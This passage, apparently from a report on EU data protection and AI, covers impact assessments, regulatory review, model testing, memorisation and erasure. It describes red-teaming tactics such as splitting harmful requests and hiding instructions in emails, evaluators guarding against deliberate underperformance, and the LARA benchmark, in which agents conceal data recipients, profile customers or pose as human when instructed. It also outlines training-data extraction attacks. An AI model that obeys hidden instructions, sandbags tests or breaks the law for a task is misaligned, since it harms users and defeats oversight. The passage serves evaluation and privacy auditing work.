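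If a DPIA already meets one of these obligations, under Article 27(4) the FRIA "shall complement" it, but the Act does not specify how. Pandit and Rintamäki tried to work this out by listing the information each assessment requires and comparing the lists.

| Part of the assessment | What the council can reuse from its DPIA | What it may have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Purposes, personal data, people affected, scale | Other data, how the provider built and tested the system, planned changes |
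| Necessity and proportionality | Reasons for processing the data | Reasons for using the AI system |
| Risks | Likelihood and severity of effects on rights | Harms in the AI Act's terms, including to health and safety |
| Measures | Security and confidentiality | Human oversight, accuracy, complaint procedures |

They also show how an assessor could trace a technical fault to the right it affects. An automated passport gate may fail to recognise some travellers because of their racial features. The direct consequence is a delay, but the right at stake is non-discrimination. The remedy is to find and reduce the bias, and to have an officer check these travellers' passports without making them worse off. They distinguish six ways in which a fault can affect a right, such as limiting it or preventing people from exercising it, because each may need a different remedy.

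The comparison is useful for anyone designing a form, but Pandit and Rintamäki compared legal texts and did not try their method on real assessments. Their list for the FRIA is also much longer than the one in Article 27. It includes details of training and testing from the provider's technical documentation, which a deployer such as a town council may never have seen. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that AI agents widen the information gaps between the company that makes the model, the company that builds a system on it, and the deployer.

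Reusing a DPIA may also carry over its gaps. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports on a note that the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero prepared for the Commission's research directorate. A DPIA should cover all fundamental rights, but Mantelero found that in practice DPIAs give limited attention to rights other than data protection. Assessors tend to justify their decisions in data protection terms, which hides their reasoning about other rights. A council might therefore show that it collected only the data it needed but hardly discuss whether its ranking treats older applicants fairly.

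Under Mantelero's note, the assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it could affect and how hard it would be to repair. The assessor does not use numerical scores or average the ratings across rights, so a very high risk to equal treatment stays visible even if every other rating is low. This only partly answers Kaminski's objection to adding up effects, because the number of people affected still counts towards the rating for each right. The note is advice for applicants for EU research funding, not official guidance on Article 27.

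DPAs have also taken an interest in the FRIA. According to the Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRIA model* (2025), the Catalan authority presented a model in January 2025 that came out of a project led by Mantelero. His earlier paper, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), traces the legal roots of the duty and sets out the elements of a template. A template makes the work easier, but ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist.

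### How the Irish authority reviews AI products

The best public account of what a DPA does with such documents comes from Ireland, where many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that it engaged with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, including language models, facial recognition, recommender systems and agents from Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and others. Its staff read thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments and compliance documents.

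These engagements are voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. A company presents a product to the Data Protection Commission (DPC) before launch, and the DPC comments while the design can still change. The DPC calls this a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". Most of the AI engagements ended in recommendations, though the DPC says it also intervened urgently where companies had not dealt with the risks properly.

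Transparency came up in 72% of cases, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Woollacott calls these cases decisions, but the charts from the Data Protection Commission (DPC) count recommendations. Some companies had a reason to say little, because a fraudster who learns how a detection system works may be able to evade it. The DPC replied that explaining the processing afterwards does not release a controller from the duty to inform people beforehand. Its other main concern was the use of legitimate interests as the legal basis for training AI. The DPC says it achieved significant improvements in both areas, as well as in data minimisation and the protection of children.

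A deputy commissioner at Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that AI now accounts for 25% of all its engagement with controllers, and that generative AI makes up 79% of that share, Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. William Fry's *A Record Breaking Year* counts 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025 across all subjects, including 298 with multinational technology companies.

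The report is stronger evidence of what the authority asks for than of what it achieves. The authority defined the categories and judged its own success. A recommendation counts the same whether the company rebuilt the product or reworded a notice. The report also does not compare these products with similar ones that companies launched without consulting the authority, so it cannot show which improvements would have happened anyway. The promises the authority obtained on AI agents in December 2026 are a clearer example of success, because the companies dropped something they had planned to do.

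The review also depends heavily on what companies write. If a company states that its filter removes almost all telephone numbers from its training data, an official can ask how the company measured this but cannot tell from the document whether the trained model still outputs such numbers.

### How developers test a model

AI safety researchers begin with the model. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how providers of models with systemic risk can carry out the evaluations that the AI Act requires. The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, and others must do so in another way. The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories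 must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

The assessment starts with a threat model, an account of who could cause the harm and by what steps. For example, a small criminal group without expert programmers might use an AI model to find a weakness in a hospital's remote access, get into the network and encrypt the patient records. Breaking the attack into steps shows which ones the group could not manage without the AI model.

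A capability evaluation then tests the model on those steps. Engineers might set up a practice network with known weaknesses and count how often the model gets in. A low success rate is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to help the model succeed. The Code therefore expects them to give the model suitable tools and to guard against it deliberately underperforming. They may also need to test a version without the usual safety training, because a model that refuses to attack the network may still be able to do so.

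Red-teaming means deliberately trying to elicit harmful behaviour. Testers often leave the safeguards on and try to get round them. They may split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts or present it as an exercise for a security course. To test an email assistant, they would hide instructions in messages and see which it follows.

The company compares the results with thresholds it set beforehand. For each systemic risk, the Code requires measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A tier might begin where the model can break into a well-defended network without expert help. The company then applies safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its output, watching accounts for misuse or restricting access to certain customers. It may go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable,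 with a margin for error. Otherwise it has to strengthen the safeguards or withhold the model.

The company reports all this to the AI Office, so the Office receives an assessment of every model that the Code covers, whereas a DPA may never see a firm's DPIA. In most cases the company must also bring in independent evaluators, and after release it must keep watching for new risks. But the company still sets the thresholds and decides whether to release the model, much as a controller decides whether its own remaining risk is high.

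### What a clean test proves

A release decision often depends on tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose testers send an assistant 300 job applications with hidden instructions and it obeys none of them. If the assistant's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. By a common statistical convention, the testers can rule out any failure rate that would make their result less likely than 5%. They can therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but no lower ones. At a rate of 1%, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures.

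As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with that result is 3 divided by the number of trials. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million, they need about 3 million. Automated tests make such numbers possible for short exchanges, but these numbers are much harder to reach when each trial is a long task with many steps.

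Even the 1% is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 trials were 30 repetitions of ten scenarios, and the assistant always reacted to the same scenario in the same way, the testers would have only ten independent observations. A clean result would then be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% across scenarios. Attackers also differ from a random sample of users, because they search for a wording that works and then reuse it. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in an actual office. More repetitions solve none of these problems, but a wider range of scenarios helps with the first.

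### LARA: testing agents against the law

Aithos (2026), a Dutch non-profit, applied this kind of testing to legal rules. Its tool, LARA, places a model in a simulated workplace as an agent with access to email, customer records, calendars and similar tools. Aithos tested 12 models in 10 scenarios, each built around one legal provision. Six provisions came from the AI Act, including the bans on social scoring and on exploiting vulnerable people. The other four were the GDPR's rules on transparency, data minimisation, purpose limitation and lawful processing.

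In one scenario, a telecoms company instructs the agent to collect details of customers' lives for advertisers while handling a routine contract change. In another, an executive has the agent book a dental appointment and pretend to be human. A second AI model, the auditor, plays the user and steers the conversation so that the agent can complete its task only by breaking the provision. Three other models read the whole conversation and the text of the law, then mark the conversation pass or fail. Human experts, including lawyers, review the verdicts and correct some.

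Over more than 3,000 runs, the models' average compliance rates ranged from 7% to 54%, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest. Mistral's model, the only European one, scored 12%. Models broke the AI Act's bans in about 80% of runs. Every model failed every run of two scenarios, one that involved assessing employees' emotional state from their messages and one that involved selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. The agents sometimes resisted. When a financial company told its assistant to conceal who received customers' data, Claude Opus 4.7 questioned the instruction in every run but still gave in 8% of the time.

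As Aithos itself says, these results allow comparisons between models but do not predict behaviour in real deployments. Aithos designed the auditor to overcome resistance and let it see the tested model's internal reasoning, which few real users can do. It did not tell the agents to obey the law, although a careful employer might. *EU-Agent-Bench*, an earlier benchmark, is closer to everyday conditions because it starts from harmless requests that an agent can fulfil either lawfully or unlawfully.

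The scoring has weaknesses too. The three judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the models tested. Human reviewers agreed with the judges 96.7% of the time, but they spent a little over 50 hours on more than 3,000 runs. That is about a minute per run, which is enough to catch an obvious mistake in a long conversation but hardly enough to form a careful legal opinion. Aithos's two accounts also differ on which model did worst. The launch article names Gemini 3.1 Pro as the worst, with breaches in 90% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with a lowest compliance rate of 7%. Euronews' *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds* (2026) attributes the 7% to a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

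A more serious problem is that in the two scenarios with the worst results, the agent's behaviour is objectionable, but a judge would need more than the transcript to find it illegal. The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the Commission interprets the workplace ban the same way in its 2025 guidelines on banned practices. On that reading, judging an employee's mood from the wording of an email is not banned, although it may well breach the GDPR. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people applies only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely, and a court might not find that an upgrade costing an extra €13 meets that test.

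LARA is still good evidence for the narrower conclusion that employers cannot count on a model to refuse an unlawful instruction and need their own limits on what an agent may do. The exact scores matter less, partly because they go out of date quickly. Within two weeks of the launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led the ranking with 63%, according to *Frontier AI just got graded on EU law. Nobody passed* (2026), a blog post by MolTrust, which sells controls for agents.

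### Using test results in an impact assessment

A firm can complete a DPIA without running the model. The personnel manager's firm could copy a sentence from the supplier's brochure about protection against hidden instructions and rate the likelihood as low without testing the claim. Article 35 does not expressly require a test, although Article 32 lists regular testing among the security measures that a controller should consider.

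With test results, the firm can give a better answer. Suppose it receives 4,000 applications a year, one in ten contains a hidden instruction, and the supplier ran 300 trials without a failure. The failure rate could still be 1%. At that rate, the firm should expect four successful manipulations a year, with a 98% chance of at least one, so it could not rate the likelihood as low.

Whether this matters depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. If a hidden instruction can only move an applicant up the list, the manager will probably notice when reading the application. If the assistant can also send mail, a single successful instruction might forward all 4,000 applications to a stranger. The firm should not give it that permission on the basis of 300 trials. A model developer can't make this judgement for the firm, because it doesn't know how many applications arrive or which permissions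 the firm has granted.

DPAs already encourage some of this. An expert report on the privacy risks of large language models, published by the EDPB in 2025, recommends threat modelling and works through three example systems, including an assistant that manages travel and appointments. The same year, the European Data Protection Supervisor issued guidance on AI risk management for EU institutions, with technical measures against problems such as biased training data and inaccurate output. The French DPA's PANAME project is developing tests for whether models leak personal data.

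A small firm has neither the staff nor the money for thousands of trials. Anyone with paid access to a model can run LARA's ten scenarios, but few firms will find one that matches their own use. The supplier is better placed to run the tests and pass on the results, including the number of trials and the kinds of attack. A firm can make this a condition of the contract. EU bodies can also test AI systems under the supervisor's guidance before putting them into use, in a pilot sandbox that the EDPS (2026) describes.

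## Personal data inside a trained model, and whether it can be removed

The personnel manager's firm can delete a rejected application from its mailbox and its backups. But if the company behind the email assistant has already trained its model on the firm's mail, parts of the application may survive in the model, where nobody can look them up or delete them. Lawyers disagree about whether such a model contains personal data. The answer depends partly on how easily someone could extract the data, which engineers also disagree about.

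### How a model memorises text

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or part of a word, and adjusts the parameters a little to make the right continuation more likely. General patterns are enough to predict most text, such as "sincerely" after "Yours" at the end of a letter. But no pattern predicts the digits of a stranger's telephone number, so the model can only get them right by retaining them. If the number appears often enough in the text, training pushes the parameters toward retaining it.

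The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI) : Test de la librairie PANAME* (2026), a call by the French data protection authority for organisations to try out a testing tool, uses faces to explain the difference between generalising and memorising. A model that generalises has learned what a human face looks like, while a model that memorises has retained the face of person number 4589. The CNIL says memorisation happens when a model is too complex or trains for too long on too little data, but that is only part of the explanation. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2019) found that memorisation began early in training and persisted despite the usual remedies for overfitting, which is when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

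Models are much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that models produced memorised text about ten times less often when developers first removed duplicates from the data. An address that appears in one letter is therefore much safer than one at the foot of 500 emails.

### Measuring what leaks

Carlini and colleagues planted "canaries" in the training data, random sequences that occur nowhere else, and measured how strongly the trained model favoured them. Suppose the canary is a nine-digit number. A tester ranks all billion possible numbers by how likely the model finds them and calculates

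exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary).

If the canary ranks first, its exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is about 20. A number that was not in the training data typically ranks near the middle, with an exposure of about 1. Because the canary is chosen at random, a high exposure is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Extraction goes further and recovers the training text itself. In 2021, Carlini and other colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate hundreds of thousands of passages. They checked 1,800 that looked memorised and found that 604 were copies of training text, some with people's names and contact details. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat one word for ever and, for about $200, collected more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text. Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME,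 ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, recalls that the word "poem" was enough to make ChatGPT reveal data.

Later models can retain much longer texts. Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1, even after trying to bypass its safeguards. Because thousands of web pages quote the novel, these results are weak evidence of whether a model would reproduce a private letter, but they do show that commercial safeguards varied greatly.

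In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive if the data came from a dating app or a psychiatric register, to use the CNIL's examples. The simplest method is to compare the model's confidence on similar records. If a diagnostic model gives a prediction with 99.8% confidence for one patient but much lower confidence for similar patients, the first patient's record may have been in the training data. A more elaborate method is to train several "shadow models", some with the record and some without it, and check which group the target model resembles.

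These attacks work poorly against large language models. Hayes and colleagues (2025) built many shadow models to run one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. Under realistic conditions, the attack ranked a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Attribute inference uses a model to fill in a missing detail about someone. An attacker who knows a person's age, sex and postcode can try different incomes and see which makes the model most confident. If the model is far more confident with €80,000 than with €20,000, the higher figure may come from that person's record, but it may also just reflect a rich neighbourhood. A careful tester therefore compares the result with that of a model trained without the person's record. With models that classify rather than write, an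 attacker can also try reconstruction, which starts from random pixels and alters them step by step until the model classifies the image as a particular person. The resulting image is often blurred but identifiable.

### Are regulators too worried?

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) criticises EU regulators for treating the release of a model almost like the release of its training data. In the paper's example, Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil is in a data set. She knows his age, job and postcode, and her attack finds a matching record. If the data set covers only part of the population, the record may belong to somebody else, and Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If it covers everyone, Alice has learned nothing, because she already knew he was in it. She could still learn his income, but only if all the matching records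 show roughly the same income.

Reconstructing training data is also difficult. Trying every possible record is infeasible once a record holds 64 bits of information, because it is like guessing a cryptographic key. Some methods need the intermediate calculations of the training process, which outsiders rarely see. Even an attacker who reconstructs a plausible record cannot check it against the original data. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that defences which badly reduce a model's accuracy are often unnecessary.

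The experiments on membership inference in large language models support this, but extraction is different. Domingo-Ferrer describes prompting as guessing, but the researchers who used the repeated word simply collected the personal data that the model produced. An attacker doesn't always need the original data for comparison either, since anyone can check a telephone number by dialling it. Nor does Alice need to be certain that Neil is in the data set. If it comes from a psychiatric clinic, a 90% chance that he is in it could do him serious harm.

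The paper also cites a finding that language models are far more vulnerable to membership inference on the data used for fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training. This matters for the email assistant because a company that fine-tunes a model on one firm's mail faces a higher risk of such attacks than one that trains on the open web.

### Does the model contain personal data?

If a model contains personal data, every company that stores a copy is processing that data under the GDPR, so it needs a legal basis and may have to handle requests to access or erase data in the model itself. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR still governs the training data, users' prompts and the model's answers about people, but not the model file.

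At the Irish DPA's request, the EDPB addressed this in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model designed to provide data about people in its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. Any other model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into it:

- that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model;
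- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

The DPA must consider all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify people, taking into account the cost, time and technology available. A model that only a firm's employees can use may therefore need less testing than one that anybody can download. The controller must document its evidence that a model is anonymous, because merely asserting this does not exempt the model from the GDPR.

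The argument that a model can contain personal data has four premises:

1. Information about an identifiable person is personal data in whatever form someone stores it.
2. Training can leave information about particular people in a model's parameters.
3. Somebody can get this information out again by means that people are reasonably likely to use.
4. If people can get information out of a model in this way, the model contains it.

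Hamburg's DPA, the HmbBfDI, had rejected the conclusion in its *Discussion Paper* (2024), five months before the EDPB's opinion. It argued that a language model does not store the name "Mia Müller" anywhere, only fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and numbers for how they tend to follow one another. None of these, it said, points to a person in the way that a vehicle identification number does. That is true of each fragment, but the individual letters in a paper file do not identify anyone either, and the file can still contain personal data. The EDPB's position is, in effect, that information can relate to a person even if only software can make the connection visible.

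The HmbBfDI also doubts that training preserves facts about individuals. It says that training turns texts into general patterns, and that a model may produce a true statement about someone by coincidence. That will often be right, since a model asked for Mia Müller's birthday may invent one. But coincidence cannot explain how models reproduced the canaries. The EDPB wants DPAs to decide case by case because a model can contain personal data even if only some people's data survives training.

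The objection about means has a firmer legal basis. According to the Court of Justice, a means of identifying someone does not count if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate effort. The HmbBfDI points out that attacks on language models require expertise and usually access to the training data for comparison, and that German law may forbid some of them. But the attack by Nasr and colleagues cost only $200, which suggests that the effort is smaller than the authority assumed. A user can also come across a stranger's address without attacking the model.

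The HmbBfDI addresses whether a model "contains" what it can produce by stressing that models generate answers afresh and do not retrieve them like database entries. It cites the Danish DPA, which compares a model to a statistical report. The comparison works for a model that has learned only averages, but a statistical report would not be considered anonymous if readers could recover someone's telephone number from it.

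Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote a Californian bill on the subject, found it "fascinating" that anyone would deny that models store private data. California has since changed its privacy law to clarify that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. The Hamburg authority seems to have changed its mind. Pesch (2025), citing two independent sources, writes that it expressly gave up its position at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training.

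### *EDPS v SRB*

A September 2025 ruling by the EU Court of Justice affects this dispute, although the case did not involve AI. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It replaced their names with codes that only it could link back to the names, then sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the SRB had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive comments.

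The Court held that such data are personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The SRB's duty to inform the commenters, however, depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments. It could, so it should have told them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) had already argued for a similar approach to language models, in which the same model may contain personal data for one user but not for another, depending on what each is likely to type. The ruling makes this view easier to defend. For example, a firm that uses a model only to sort invoices, through a service that blocks other prompts, can argue that it has no reasonable means of obtaining anyone's data from the model.

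Developers gain less from the ruling. Deloitte lacked the key to the codes, but no key is needed if a model has memorised an email signature and outputs the name along with the number. A developer that publishes its model must also expect people with better tools to download it. The ruling therefore makes the EDPB's test depend more on who holds the model, but it does not make models anonymous in general.

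### If the training was unlawful

Suppose the assistant's maker had no legal basis for training on private mail. The EDPB distinguishes three situations.

| Does the model still contain the data? | Who uses it? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The company that trained it | The DPA decides case by case; an order to delete the data also prevents their further use in the model |
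| Yes | Another company | That company must have checked whether the developer obtained and used the data lawfully |
| No, the developer has made the model anonymous | Either | None for running the model, because the GDPR does not apply to it |

How thorough the second company's check must be depends on the risk, but the company should at least find out where the data came from and whether a court or DPA has found an infringement. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat this declaration as conclusive. The HmbBfDI was more lenient, holding that violations during training concern only the developer. This position would have spared small deployers an investigation they can hardly carry out, but it would also have let them buy a model from a known offender without any check.

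A DPA can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the data set. If that is impossible, the DPA may even order the erasure of the whole data set or the model itself, if this is proportionate. Retraining the model may be a milder alternative. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the models it had developed with its users' pictures.

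A company that breaks the law when training a model could make the model anonymous and keep using it, but the DPA can still penalise the company for the training. The company also has to prove that the model is anonymous.

Erasure is harder once a model is public, because others may have modified it and published their own versions. The CNIL offers a tool, Genmod, for tracing how openly available models derive from one another. It can show which models may contain the same personal data, but it cannot withdraw them.

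### Differential privacy

A developer can also limit in advance how much a model learns from any single record. The standard method is differential privacy. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

M(D) is the model trained on D. It varies between runs because the training procedure adds random noise. Any outcome must be about as likely with Neil's record as without it, so the finished model reveals little about whether his record was used in training. ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ (delta), which is normally tiny, allows for rare exceptions.

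Leaving δ aside, if ε is 1, an outcome can be at most 2.7 times as likely with Neil's record as without it. If ε is 8, the limit is about 2,980 times. Suppose Alice initially sees a 1-in-1,000 chance that Neil is in the data. At ε = 1, even a perfect attack can raise her estimate only to 0.27%. At ε = 8, it could raise it to 75%. Real attacks usually achieve far less than these limits, but a company that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε guarantees very little.

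The developer obtains the guarantee by capping each example's influence on the parameters and adding noise at every training step. The noise hides individuals but also rare facts that the model should learn. Domingo-Ferrer warns of double-digit drops in accuracy at values of ε that offer meaningful protection, and cites work in which ordinary measures against overfitting gave a better balance between privacy and accuracy. Carlini and colleagues had found such measures insufficient. Domingo-Ferrer attributes the difference partly to the canaries, which are so unusual that an attacker can find them easily. Tests with canaries therefore overstate the risk to the average person, though not to someone whose data are also unusual, such as a patient with a rare disease.

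In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from the start with ε of at most 2. Google found no detectable memorisation and judged the model about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than to each person. If someone's telephone number appears in four sequences, the effective ε for that number can reach 4 × 2 = 8, which brings the factor back to 2,980.

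### Unlearning: erasure requests and dangerous knowledge

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without that data, but repeating months of training for each erasure request is impractical. Researchers have therefore developed faster methods, such as briefly training the model to give worse answers on the unwanted material while keeping its other answers stable.

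Data protection lawyers and AI safety researchers want to remove information from trained models for different purposes. An erasure request under Article 17 of the GDPR may cover as little as one address, but requests keep coming and each one concerns a different person. AI safety researchers want to remove whole areas of knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, without damaging the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. They also have to expect a more determined opponent, who may have a copy of the model and train it further to recover what was removed.

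To test erasure, Maini and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, trained models on questions and answers about them, and then tried to remove some. Because these authors are fictional, a tester can compare the result with a model that never encountered them. None of the methods they tried came close enough to matching such a model. Łucki and colleagues (2024) tested the removal of dangerous knowledge and found that several methods mainly hide it, and that a little further training, even on unrelated text, can bring much of it back. Newer methods resist such retraining for longer, but a developer should not rely on unlearning alone once outsiders can modify the model.

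Unlearning can help reveal the data it removes. Domingo-Ferrer describes an attack that estimates a deleted record by comparing a simple model before and after unlearning, though a real attacker would find it hard to confirm the estimate. Many companies block certain answers instead. The EDPB accepts output filters as a way to reduce the impact on people, but a DPA assessing whether a model is anonymous must also consider direct access to the model, which bypasses filters on the finished service.

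Filtering data before training holds up better than trying to remove knowledge afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. These models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for far longer than models treated after training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Similarly, the email assistant can repeat a letter in a mailbox it can read, even if the underlying model has not memorized it.

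Filters catch some kinds of personal data more reliably than others. A program can recognise email addresses by their form, but not every remark that identifies a colleague. Even a filter that removes 99% of 100 million telephone numbers leaves a million behind. A developer also has to decide what to filter before training, when it cannot know who will later ask for erasure. Filtering and removing duplicates are still the better first step, and unlearning can deal with some of what remains.

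### PANAME

Whatever method a developer chooses, someone has to check whether it worked. The CNIL and three partners have built an open-source software library for this, called PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models). The CNIL's *PANAME* (26 June 2025) explains that researchers had described many privacy attacks, but the papers were scattered, the code was rarely fit for use in a company, and there was no common standard. The PEReN, the French government's technical unit for digital regulation, was mainly responsible for developing the library. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributed its knowledge of attacks, a project led by the research institute Inria provided scientific direction, and the CNIL steered the work and supplied the legal framework.

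The CNIL put the first version of PANAME, a library for auditing AI models, online on 8 December 2026 (Aubard, 2026, *PANAME*). To run an audit, the user connects the library to a model, sets up the data sets, runs an attack, calculates measures of risk and generates a report. The attacks include membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction. They can run with or without access to the model's internals, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME*. An auditor can therefore also test a model available only through a company's online interface.

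About thirty companies volunteered, unpaid, to try the library before its release. The CNIL reminded them that a leakage test may itself involve processing personal data, so they had to identify a legal basis, restrict access to the results and make no decisions about individuals based on them. Aubard reports that the CNIL called their feedback very positive and also received suggestions for improvement. Such feedback is good evidence that companies can use the tool, but not of how many leaks it misses.

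The CNIL warns that a negative result does not definitively rule out a leak. This is partly a statistical limit of any test that finds no failures, but it also depends on the quality of the attack. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model leaks, and uses an attack that would detect a leak 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the attack finds nothing, the chance of a leak is still 0.35/0.85, or about 41%. With an attack that detects 90% of leaks, it falls to 9%. Membership inference against large language models is often closer to the weaker attack, so a company that wants to call such a model anonymous will need to try extraction too.

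## Collecting less data, and the data that safety work needs

Developers can keep personal data out of a model more easily than they can remove it later, so what they collect matters a great deal. Data minimisation allows them only the personal data that their purpose requires. This rule is simple to apply to a payroll system, which needs salaries and bank details but usually not religion. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that people will use to write poems, check contracts and ask about illnesses, because almost any text might make the model slightly better at something. After release, the company also has safety reasons to look at more data. It cannot catch a user who is planning an attack without examining conversations, and it may be unable to tell whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it.

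### What a general-purpose model needs

Which data are necessary depends on what they are for. "Improving our services" is too vague a purpose. "Training a language model" is clearer, but it could justify collecting nearly any text. A developer can be more precise by stating separate purposes for collecting text, training the general model, adapting it to a product and running that product. If the developer wants to reuse data from one stage in another, Article 6(4) requires it to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it obtained the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for people, and the safeguards.

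Minimisation limits only personal data, so a developer that trains on a trillion words after removing private addresses may comply better than one that trains on a thousand letters from patients. One practical test of whether a developer needs a category of data is to leave it out and see whether the model gets worse at its task. A language model loses nothing of value if it is trained without private telephone numbers, but without any names it could not answer a question about who governs France.

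### The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping

Web scraping means using software to copy large amounts of material from websites. The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 list steps a developer could take before and after scraping. Before scraping, the developer could consider synthetic data, define precise criteria for what to collect, and filter out certain categories of data. It could also skip sites that clearly oppose scraping and sites that by their nature contain certain kinds of data, such as a patients' forum. Afterwards, the developer could search the text for patterns such as email addresses, and anonymise personal data or replace it with invented data.

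The developer also needs a legal basis. It cannot ask everyone on the web for consent, and Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) explains that the EDPB does not consider publishing something online to be consent. That leaves legitimate interest, with the same three conditions as for the email assistant.

1. The interest must be legitimate. According to the law firm summary Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, developing a general-purpose model can qualify even if it has no fixed end use yet.
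2. The processing must be necessary. Here the lack of a fixed use starts to hurt the developer, because indiscriminate crawling weakens its case, as does ignoring synthetic or pseudonymised data.
3. People's interests must not take precedence. As Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* points out, the EDPB recognises that mass collection may discourage people from speaking freely. What they can expect depends on the kind of website and on whether it tries to keep scrapers out.

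The draft is more lenient on special category data. In *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about search engines, the Court of Justice held that the ban on processing such data applies to a search engine operator within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to act when someone asks it to remove a link. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning can apply to special category data that a developer collects incidentally, provided the developer takes measures to prevent such data from being collected and spread.

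Lawyers for business have attacked this analogy. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for admitting that a developer may not know what it has collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but complains that the requirements do not always reflect these limits. It also notes that a search engine can remove a link for one person, whereas a model's developer can only filter the output. This is a good objection, but it supports stricter rules as easily as looser ones, because a developer that cannot undo a mistake has more reason to filter data before training.

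In *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, the scraping company Zyte objects to how much weight the EDPB gives to robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid on a website. Zyte warns that turning this old technical convention into a legal barrier would disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. Zyte has a commercial interest, but it is right that the file records the site owner's wishes. Someone who posted about a divorce on a forum may object to scraping even if the owner allows it.

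EPIC, an American privacy organisation, urged the EDPB in October to go much further and declare that developers can almost never lawfully scrape personal data for AI training. EPIC also criticises the guidelines for excluding data brokers that scrape the web and sell the results without intending to train a model themselves. This gap is narrower than EPIC suggests, because the guidelines cover developers that obtain such data sets and the GDPR still binds the brokers.

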